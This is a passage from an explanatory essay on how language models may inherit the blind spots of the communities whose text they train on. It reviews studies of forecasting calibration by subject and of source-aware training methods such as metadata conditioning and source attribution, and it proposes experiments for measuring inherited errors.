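| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 23.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | −1.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

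All six models used the records for new predictions. Five also gave considerably more weight to the more accurate man's natural explanations, but almost no extra weight to his spiritual ones. Llama, the sixth, gave him extra weight only on new predictions.

The models may have ignored the record on spiritual explanations because these seemed too unlikely for anyone's word to matter. When neither man supported a spiritual explanation, its average rating was 7 or less. Guan therefore told the models that they had lived in Harrow all their lives and that everyone there knew the spirits were real. This raised the average rating of unsupported spiritual explanations to between 26 and 63. Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 still had a *D* of 25 to 27 for natural explanations and only 5 to 9 for spiritual ones. DeepSeek showed a smaller gap, and Qwen's disappeared. So low plausibility could explain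 Qwen's original gap but not the gaps in these other four models.

The models' judgments also depended on how the more accurate man said he made his predictions. In some prompts he said he read a marked post in the water, and in others he said a river spirit showed him what would happen. His record was the same in both, but the models gave his natural explanations less extra credit when he mentioned the spirit. Claude Sonnet's *D* fell from 22.9 to 7.9. The models still gave the man's spiritual explanations almost no extra credit for his record.

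These results show that some models can learn how reliable a source is from a record in the prompt and limit that judgment to certain subjects. They don't show that models set these limits correctly between professional fields. Rivers and spirits are much more distinct subjects than company earnings and elections, and models have probably read many warnings not to confuse science with religion. The explanations also had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show how much trust the more accurate man deserved.

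The results for natural explanations are a reason for concern. Someone who predicts river levels well has not shown that he knows about fevers, cattle or orchard blight, yet GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave him at least as much extra credit for natural explanations as for new river predictions. If models treat professional sources the same way, the newspaper's excellent record on earnings would make them trust its election coverage too. Ballantyne's epistemic trespassers, who make judgments outside their field of expertise, benefit from the same mistake.

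A version of the experiment with professional fields would need each source's record on two subjects. The prompt could show that one source was right about 18 of 20 earnings reports and 11 of 20 elections, while another was right about 12 of the earnings reports and 17 of the elections. If a model then followed the first source on earnings and the second on elections, it would be tracking reliability by subject. Researchers could also leave out the election records to see whether the model used the earnings records to choose which source to follow on elections.

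### Calibration and the Brier score

A model's own reliability can also be measured by subject, and forecasts are convenient for this because we eventually learn what happened. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as the forecaster predicts, so that it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested calibration on 300 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 20 events a probability above 90%, and only 14 of them happened.

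Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone when to take an umbrella. The *Brier score* also rewards telling the days apart:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the forecast probability, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast of rain scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

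Brier scores for different subjects are hard to compare, because some subjects have more predictable answers. If only 10% of the events in a category happen, saying 10% every time scores 0.09 without any knowledge of the subject. In general, a forecaster who always gives the *base rate* *ȳ*, the share of events that happen, scores *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*). Researchers can correct for this with a skill score:

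$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{Brier score}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}$$

The correction can change which subjects look easy. In Nel's results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score on elections (0.172) than on sports (0.193), but only 21% of the election questions had the answer "yes", compared with 35% of the sports questions. By the formula above, its skill was about −0.04 on elections and 0.15 on sports. It did slightly worse on elections than someone who always gave the base rate, although that person would have needed to know the base rate in advance.

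### Which subjects are hard to forecast?

Several studies of models from 2024 and 2025 break their results down by subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) gave four models 25 questions on each of six subjects. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and supplied news articles with each question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used 3,000 questions from the betting market Polymarket and gave six models only the question. The table leaves out the categories with the fewest questions.

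| Study | Questions per subject | Did better on | Did worse on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karkar and Chopra, four models | 25 | Geopolitics (84% to 88% right) | Finance (40% to 56%), sports (48% to 60%) |
| Lu, 11 of 12 models | More than 80 each | Politics | Economics |
| Nel, Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 to 83 | Entertainment (79%), sports (76%) | Cryptocurrency (36%) |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 to 745 | Weather (Brier score of 0.129) | Geopolitics (0.229) |

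The results conflict on which subjects are hardest for models. Sports was among the hardest subjects for Karkar and Chopra's models and among the easiest for Nel's. Geopolitics was the easiest subject in one study and the hardest for Claude Opus 4.6 in another. Even on the same 34 geopolitical questions, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102, less than half that of Opus 4.6.

Small samples explain some of this. With 25 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 10 percentage points, so a true accuracy of 50% could easily be measured as 40% or 60%. Nel's smallest categories are even less informative, with six questions on world affairs, four on economics and one on science. The difference between geopolitics and finance in Karkar and Chopra's study is probably too large to be chance, but it may reflect the questions more than the subject. Whether a share index will close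 above a certain level is often nearly a coin toss, while a dramatic change in world affairs usually doesn't happen by the deadline. Lu suggests a similar reason for the poor results on economics, where many questions required picking the narrow range that a figure such as inflation would fall into.

None of these results supports the idea that models inherited a weakness on foreign politics from a press that understands markets better. If anything, the results from Karkar and Chopra and from Lu suggest the opposite. But comparing subjects can't settle the matter, because it doesn't show how well the press did on the same questions.

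News excerpts sometimes made models' forecasts less accurate. When Karkar and Chopra added up to ten excerpts to each question, GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance rose from 40% to 68%, but DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment fell from 68% to 40%. One model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, then switched to the wrong answer when given headlines that such an increase was likely. If reporters often treat proposals as decisions, a model that relies on their reports will make the same mistake.

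A model's memory of earlier events may also affect its forecasts. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, about past events and then had them forecast similar future ones. Forecasts were worse when a model misremembered how the similar events had turned out. Failing to remember them at all was about a third as strongly associated with bad forecasts. This suggests that false memories may do more harm than gaps in memory, but the study is observational, and events that are easy to misremember may also be hard to forecast.

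Bhaskara and colleagues could not yet check forecasts of future events against outcomes, so they measured how far each forecast was from the market price. The market price is a reasonable substitute for the truth in general, but a poor one for studying blind spots. If most traders shared a mistake, a model that avoided it would look less accurate.

AI forecasters have since improved a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that the best systems are now probably about as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasters scored 0.26 points per question less than a team of ten professionals, a difference that chance could easily explain. A team of all 274 AI forecasters scored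 12.08 points less, so selecting the best worked much better than including everyone. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the next task is to find out how well this success carries over to less traditional kinds of question. Equal overall scores may also hide differences between subjects, as they do for the newspaper and the specialist.

### A grid of communities and subjects

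Researchers could look for inherited blind spots systematically by filling in a grid with a row for each source community and a column for each subject. They would choose questions whose answers they can establish independently, collect each community's answers, and ask the model the same questions. The grid would need to record signed errors, which show the direction of a mistake as well as its size.

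Accuracy and Brier scores leave out the direction. Suppose the candidate whom investors prefer wins half of all elections. A newspaper that always gives that candidate an 80% chance and a commentator who always says 20% both have a Brier score of 0.34. Their average signed errors are +30 and −30 percentage points. For community *c* and subject *s*, with *n<sub>s</sub>* questions, the signed error is

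$$b_{c,s}=\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}(p_{c,i}-y_i)$$

The questions on a subject must all be worded in the same direction. If some were about whether the investors' candidate would win and others about whether that candidate would lose, the newspaper's errors would cancel out.

Here is a small grid with invented numbers, in percentage points:

| | Will profits beat expectations? | Will the investors' candidate win? | Will interest rates rise? | Will the war end within three months? |
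|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial press | +2 | +20 | +5 | −10 |
| Regional specialists | +10 | −2 | −6 | +3 |
| Model | +6 | +14 | −2 | −5 |

The model's errors look more like those of the press. To measure this, researchers could calculate a correlation between the model's errors *m<sub>s</sub>* and each community's:

$$r_c=\frac{\sum_s b_{c,s}\,m_s}{\sqrt{\sum_s b_{c,s}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s m_s^2}}$$

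Unlike the usual correlation, this one does not subtract the averages first. The choice to ask whether a war will end or whether it will continue is arbitrary, and reversing all the questions on one subject in this way doesn't change the result. The correlation is 0.89 for the press and 0.15 for the specialists. Elections account for most of the press figure, so a real study would need many more than four subjects.

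A high correlation with one community's errors would not by itself show that a model inherited that community's blind spots, because surprising events make everyone wrong together. If two forecasters who have never met both say 30% for every question, their errors are identical. Li and colleagues found that different models' squared errors had an average correlation of 0.42 on events up to the end of 2024 and 0.62 on events after the middle of 2025. The models' similar, cautious forecasts may explain the increase without any shared false belief. The grid therefore needs a second community. An unexpected result affects the errors of both the press and the specialists, so it can't easily explain why the model's errors resemble one group's more than the other's.

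The grid would also need many questions. With 25 questions on a subject and outcomes split about evenly, chance alone could easily produce a signed error of 10 points. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about 400 questions. Comparing the model with the press takes fewer, because the outcome cancels out when their errors on the same question are subtracted. Showing that a model agrees with a profession is therefore easier than showing that both are wrong.

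For forecasts, researchers would have to record the community's answers before the events, from surveys or published articles. To rule out look-ahead bias, they would need a model whose training data ended before the events and that answered without searching the web. Omissions would need a separate grid. Outside experts would list the important facts, and each cell would show how many of them an answer left out.

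Researchers could use a completed grid to check the first three tests of inheritance for many subjects at once. For the fourth, they could fill in the model's row twice, once for a model trained with the financial press and once for a model trained without it. If the model inherits the financial press's blind spot, its error on elections should shrink when it is trained without that source. Its error on earnings might well grow, because it would also lose the financial press's best reporting. That is a reason to consider keeping the articles in training and labeling them instead.

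## Training a model to keep track of who said what

Developers usually discard a document's web address, author and date before training a model on it, as Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi note in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025). The model then learns to predict the words of a financial newspaper's story and a regional specialist's essay without any label showing which is which. It may be able to infer this from the style, but it gets no feedback on whether the inference is right. *Source-aware training* is any method that gives the model information about a document's source.

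Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe the loss with a simplified model that has learned from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, its prediction is a blend:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{f} p(y\mid x,f)\;p(f\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the text so far, *y* is what comes next and *f* is the source. The first factor is the prediction for text from source *f*. The second is the model's estimate of how likely the text is to come from *f*. A label gives the source, so the model no longer has to infer it.

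In the earlier example, the press published 900 articles on an election, 30% of them right, and regional specialists published 100, 90% of them right. If a question contains no hint of a source, the model gives the press a weight of 0.9 and is right 36% of the time. If the wording makes both sources equally likely, the model is right 60% of the time (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9). It would be right 90% of the time with the specialists' label and 30% with the press's label.

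Castillo and colleagues point out that without labels, whoever writes the prompt controls the model's guess about the source. A few sentences in the style of Reddit could be enough to make a model continue in that style. By the same reasoning, an investor who asks about an election in the language of the financial pages would tend to get the answer those pages would give.

### Placing a web address before each document

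The most common form of source-aware training is *metadata conditioning*, in which developers put a label, such as the web address, before each document. It goes back to CTRL, a model that Keskar and colleagues introduced in 2019. CTRL's training documents began with "control codes", such as the website a text came from, and users could later choose a code to steer what the model wrote.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to ordinary pretraining with a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document follows a label naming its website, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model learns to predict the document but not the label, because training on the labels slightly hurt results in early tests. For the last 10%, the model trains on documents without labels, so that it also works for users who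 don't supply a label.

Without the second stage, a model that had seen only labeled documents averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests when the questions had no label, compared with 55.7 for a model trained the usual way. Mixing labeled and unlabeled documents throughout training gave 56.4, slightly less than MeCo's 56.7.

The main comparison used models with 1.6 billion parameters. One of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions.

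| Training | Tokens | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 billion | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Standard, with text chosen by a quality filter | 160 billion | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| Standard, with more text | 240 billion | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 56.7 | 38.5 |

MeCo used 33% less text and almost no extra computation to match the model trained on 240 billion tokens. It also helped at three other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and on two other text collections. But it did worse than standard training on three of the ten tests. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost.

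The gain on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that labels help a model reject falsehoods in particular, including shared errors, because more text and better text also produced most of that gain.

Labels apparently help because they mark which documents belong together, even if they contain no information about who wrote them. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, so that Wikipedia might become "7dsjuj3a-olp0", the average score was again 56.7. Topic labels written by another model worked about as well (56.6), but the ending of the address alone, such as "org", worked less well (56.2).

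Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may learn to give more weight to documents from useful sources, or it may just organize information better without learning which sources are good. Only the first would help much with blind spots, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

Real web addresses are also useful when added to a question. On a test of everyday knowledge, the MeCo model got 60.9% right with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Even an invented address, factquizmaster.com, improved some scores. So the model had learned to predict different text for different sites, and it could use an unfamiliar site's name to predict what kind of text would appear there. These tests don't address the harder question of whether it would also give a newspaper's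 mistaken answer under one label and the correct answer under another.

### When a label makes the model worse

A model that always sees a label gets less practice at working out the source for itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this drawback in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial languages, where they knew exactly how each text was generated.

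Their texts were strings of symbols, generated by a program that applied rules at five levels. Each level had two possible sets of rules, which gave 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible grammars. A label identified the sets the program had used at the first level, the first three levels or all five. Half of the training texts had the label and the other half had blanks in its place. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an unlabeled text and checked whether it completed the text grammatically.

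| Levels revealed in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given only five symbols, the models trained on detailed labels almost always failed. Given 25 or more, they did about as well as the model trained without labels, or slightly better. The researchers also tried to read the grammar from the models' internal activity. After short prompts, they did little better than chance for the models trained on detailed labels, but much better for the one trained without labels.

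In the formula for the blend, labels make *p*(*y*|*x*, *f*) easier to learn and *p*(*f*|*x*) harder. The models' average prediction error on unlabeled text was the same with and without labels in training, so the two effects roughly canceled. The error fell substantially when the researchers also supplied labels at test time.

Real questions often look like the short prompts. A person who types "Who will win the election?" gives the model no label and almost no clue to a source. But real text varies much more than text from 32 grammars, and a web address reveals less about a document than a complete set of rules would.

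Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found a milder form of the same pattern on real web pages. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, labeling each page with its full web address, a quality score from 0 to 5, or one of 576 combinations of topic and format. Only the address sped up learning. It raised the average score on nine tests from 46.7 to 47.8 when each question followed five solved examples, but from 46.7 to 46.9 without the examples. With the examples, the model trained on addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match standard training on 100 billion.

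The researchers also tried to repeat MeCo's result and failed. Their MeCo model scored 46.7 with the five examples, the same as the model with standard training. They mention differences in the text, the model and the scoring software as possible reasons. Topic labels didn't speed up learning, but they helped steer what the model wrote.

Some of the labels may have been too coarse. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with quality scores to one decimal place and with free-form descriptions of each document's topic. Both raised the average to 47.3, while whole-number scores and the 576 fixed categories still didn't help. Combining the address with the finer quality score sped up early training but made no difference by the end.

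This second study also tested placing the label after the document, where the model had to predict it. In that position, the detailed topic descriptions still gave 47.3, but the address gave only 46.8. An address at the front may help partly because it often ends with a short summary of the page, which makes the following words easier to predict. That benefit comes from knowing the subject, so it has little to do with keeping track of who wrote the text.

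Developers have started to use such labels when training models they release. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model whose training examples each began with a label giving the text's type (such as code, book or web page), language, domain and source. At first the model learned to predict the label along with the text. Later in training, its developers stopped counting errors on the label, because they expected the model to have learned how to use it by then.

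### News from four continents

The test with data closest to a profession's text is in *MAPLE*, where Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models from scratch on English-language news, placing the web address, country and continent before each article. They trained control models on the same articles without these labels.

The researchers then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. The country appeared only in the label, not in the question. Each question had two countries with different correct answers, and a model succeeded only if its preference between the two answers moved in the right direction for both countries.

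| Labels used | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| In training only | 0% | 0% |
| With the question only | 6.04% | 21.36% |
| Both | 7.78% | 24.13% |

Scores of zero are unavoidable when the prompt has no label, because the two versions of a question are then identical. Training with labels added 2.77 percentage points to the larger model's score. Most of the switching between answers came from naming the country in the prompt, which worked even for a model that had never seen such labels. Even the best model failed on three quarters of the questions, though larger models might do much better.

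Country labels may also be easier to use than profession labels. Both answers about the census are correct in their own country, and the country's name is almost enough to infer the answer. But a financial newspaper and a regional specialist give incompatible answers about the same election, and their names don't indicate which is right.

Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models on news from three of the four continents and tested them on news from the fourth. Whatever labels they had, these models predicted the fourth continent's news worse than models trained on all four did. Labels help a model organize its training text but can't make up for missing text. So labels alone could not have fixed ChatGPT's forecasts for Chinese companies if, as Cao and colleagues concluded, its training data lacked the Chinese news.

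### Naming the document behind an answer

One can ask a model to name the source of its answer instead of giving it a source beforehand. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a model to do this from memory. A chatbot that searches the web can also give references, but it may have based its answer on something it learned earlier.

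They used 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four invented people, such as where Lora Johnston works. Every document had an identifier made from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The method had two stages:

1. **Pretraining with identifiers.** TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, learned to predict all the documents, with their identifiers included in the text.
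2. **Training on questions.** The model learned to answer questions and add the identifier of the supporting document. These examples covered only half of the documents, and the researchers tested the model on the other half.

When the identifier appeared once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model could seldom name the source of a single fact, probably because it had learned to connect the identifier with the whole document. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 80.9% without identifiers. For the questions it answered correctly, its first choice of source document was right 47.3% of the time.

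Repeating the identifiers increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Another method takes less compute to train. The identifier appears only once, at the end of the document, and the model recites the rest of the document before giving the identifier, which makes every answer longer. Both methods also needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order.

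Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the model could have guessed the document from the surname in the question. They compared its top ten choices for pairs of questions about different people with the same surname and found little overlap, so it was not simply matching names. With random numbers as identifiers, the model still chose the right document 39.8% of the time.

Such references would let a reader see that a claim about an election came from a financial newspaper. But in the experiment, each fact came from only one document and its reordered copies. If 630 articles contain the same mistake, citing one of them doesn't tell the reader that they all belong to one community. The reference may also make the answer more convincing to a reader who trusts the newspaper. Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by teaching models to cite only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia,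 but someone would have to decide which sources are reliable.

### Can a model learn whom to believe?

Ideally, a model would learn which sources are reliable without being told. The best-known experiments on this are from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now long outdated.

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unsourced descriptions, each agreeing with one of the outlets. The researchers varied how often these descriptions agreed with TechNews, then asked GPT-3 about the other 20 chatbots.

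| Share of unsourced descriptions that agreed with TechNews | How often GPT-3 followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

GPT-3 therefore learned which outlet to follow and applied this to chatbots for which it had no other evidence. When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model followed it almost always, rather than three quarters of the time. This is the best policy when nothing else is known. The results only show that the model could recall the better outlet's description. Berglund and colleagues also tested whether it would act on the description, for example by answering in German if the chatbot was described as doing so, but early results were inconclusive.

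*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tests whether a source's record changes how much a model later learns from that source. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each definition of an alias began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Other training examples were questions and answers about the aliases, such as a question about what xyz did and the answer "Queen". Definitions with the first tag agreed with these answers, while definitions with the second contradicted them.

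The researchers then trained the model, a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, without any questions that confirmed or contradicted them. The model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was larger in bigger ones. It also appeared in three other model families.

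When definitions with the reliable tag were true 95% of the time, the model learned the false ones among them more readily than it learned true definitions with the other tag. The source's good record made the model more likely to learn its occasional errors. Training models to trust good newspapers could carry the same risk. If a newspaper is nearly always right about earnings, a model may also learn its errors about elections more readily.

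Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not fully explain the effect, and some of the results are odd. When they asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The effect also usually appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition.

No one appears to have repeated either experiment on a current frontier model. The tags mattered more in bigger models, so they might matter even more in today's models, but this is a guess.

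### Agreement is not the same as truth

In both experiments, a source was reliable if the rest of the training text agreed with it, and the researchers had made sure that the rest of the text was correct. When a profession has a blind spot, the rest of the text may well contain the same mistake as the source.

In the election example, a model that judged sources by agreement would wrongly conclude that the press is more reliable than the specialists, and labels would help it make this mistake consistently. Of the 1,000 articles, 640 give the wrong answer and 360 the right one. A press article is wrong 70% of the time, so the chance that it agrees with another article picked at random is about 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 56%. A specialist's article is wrong 10% of the time, so the chance is about 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.36 = 39%.

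Newspapers report election results, so a model that connects each forecast with the later result can learn from the text alone that the press was wrong. Share prices and company earnings also become public. But there was no widely reported right answer to compare with the old kidney formula, and there is none for most questions about why a government fell. A model is therefore more likely to learn whom to trust about forecasts than about explanations.

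Even a correct judgment of a source can be too general. If most of the claims a model can check are about earnings, a newspaper that is good on earnings will have a better overall record than a regional specialist. A model that assigns each source a single level of trust would then follow the newspaper on elections too.

A model might learn to trust a source more on some subjects than on others, but neither Berglund and colleagues nor Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this. Guan's village experiment showed that some models can limit their trust to certain subjects when the prompt contains a source's record. Learning such limits in training, from millions of documents with no record attached, is much harder.

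Metadata conditioning avoids part of this problem because the model doesn't have to rate the newspaper. Under the newspaper's label, it can learn to predict good answers on earnings and bad ones on elections. But someone still has to choose a label for each question, or the model goes back to the blend. Users won't know which label to choose, so the developer would have to add it automatically, perhaps using a grid of how reliable each community is on each subject.

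### Labels, filters or better text in the prompt

An alternative to labeling is to remove the bad articles, which might seem simpler. To compare the two, suppose again that the press writes 99% of the articles on company earnings and is right 95% of the time, while the regional specialists write the other 1% and are right 30% of the time. The table shows how often a model would be right if it learned the remaining text perfectly.

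| What the developer does | Elections | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | 94% |
| Removes all press articles | 90% | 30% |
| Removes only press articles on elections | 90% | 94% |
| Labels all articles and always uses the specialists' label | 90% | 30% |
| Labels all articles and chooses the label by subject | 90% | 95% |

A careful filter does almost as well as careful labeling, and both require knowing which community is reliable on which subject. A developer who gets this wrong can change a label after training but would have to retrain the model to restore deleted articles. Removing nine tenths of the text on elections could also leave the model with too little to learn from. Labels preserve the press's view for people who want it, such as a researcher studying what investors expected. A filter, however, works even when the question has no label.

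The evidence for filtering is better than the evidence for labelling the errors themselves. In the studies of programmers, a model trained without low-quality Python functions wrote fewer of them. Gao and colleagues made the only direct comparison of the two methods, and they measured general ability. MeCo scored 56.7 and the filter 56.0, but the text had already been through the same filter, so a second pass had little left to remove. The two methods can also be used together, since MeCo's training text was filtered.

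Filters score pages on general quality, so they can discard the rare correct account when it appears on a badly written page. Pan and colleagues found many accounts with authoritative support among web documents that a standard quality filter would have discarded. A filter that gives polished professional prose higher scores might keep the financial newspaper and discard posts by a local blogger who understood the election.

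A third approach is to put better text in the prompt instead of changing the training. It has the strongest results so far, because adding Chinese news removed the gap between ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's forecasts. It can also supply facts that were missing from training, which labels can't do. Adding an instruction takes even less work, but as with reminders about security, it helps only if the model has already learned what to do.

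Finding the right text for each question is difficult. Ordinary web search closed only part of the gap between the two models' forecasts. If many search results contain a profession's mistake, the repetition effect that Schuster found could also lead a model to favor it.

Asking the model to judge the documents first may not help much. In a small trial described in *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b rated how trustworthy its retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, a difference of about one question if the trial used all 817 questions.

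A model that accepts whatever is in the prompt would score well on a test where the added text is always right. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends testing models on three versions of the same question, one with a verified update, one with a plausible but false update, and one with too little evidence to decide. Researchers would record in advance which source should prevail and count how often the model changes its answer when it shouldn't. They would also vary how persuasively the text is written, separately from who wrote it.

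No one appears to have tested labels on a professional blind spot, and the same precautions would be useful in such a test. Researchers could train four copies of a model on the same articles about elections and earnings: one with no labels, one with the real sources, one with the real sources and subjects, and one with the source labels shuffled among the articles. They would then ask each copy about elections whose results are known, with no label, with the press's label and with the specialists' label.

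If labels work as intended, the specialists' label should correct the election answers only in the copies trained with the real sources. If it also corrected them in the copy with shuffled labels, the model would be responding to what the words "regional specialist" suggest rather than to anything it had learned about the specialists' articles. A model that had learned to write like the specialists should also get worse at questions about earnings when given their label.
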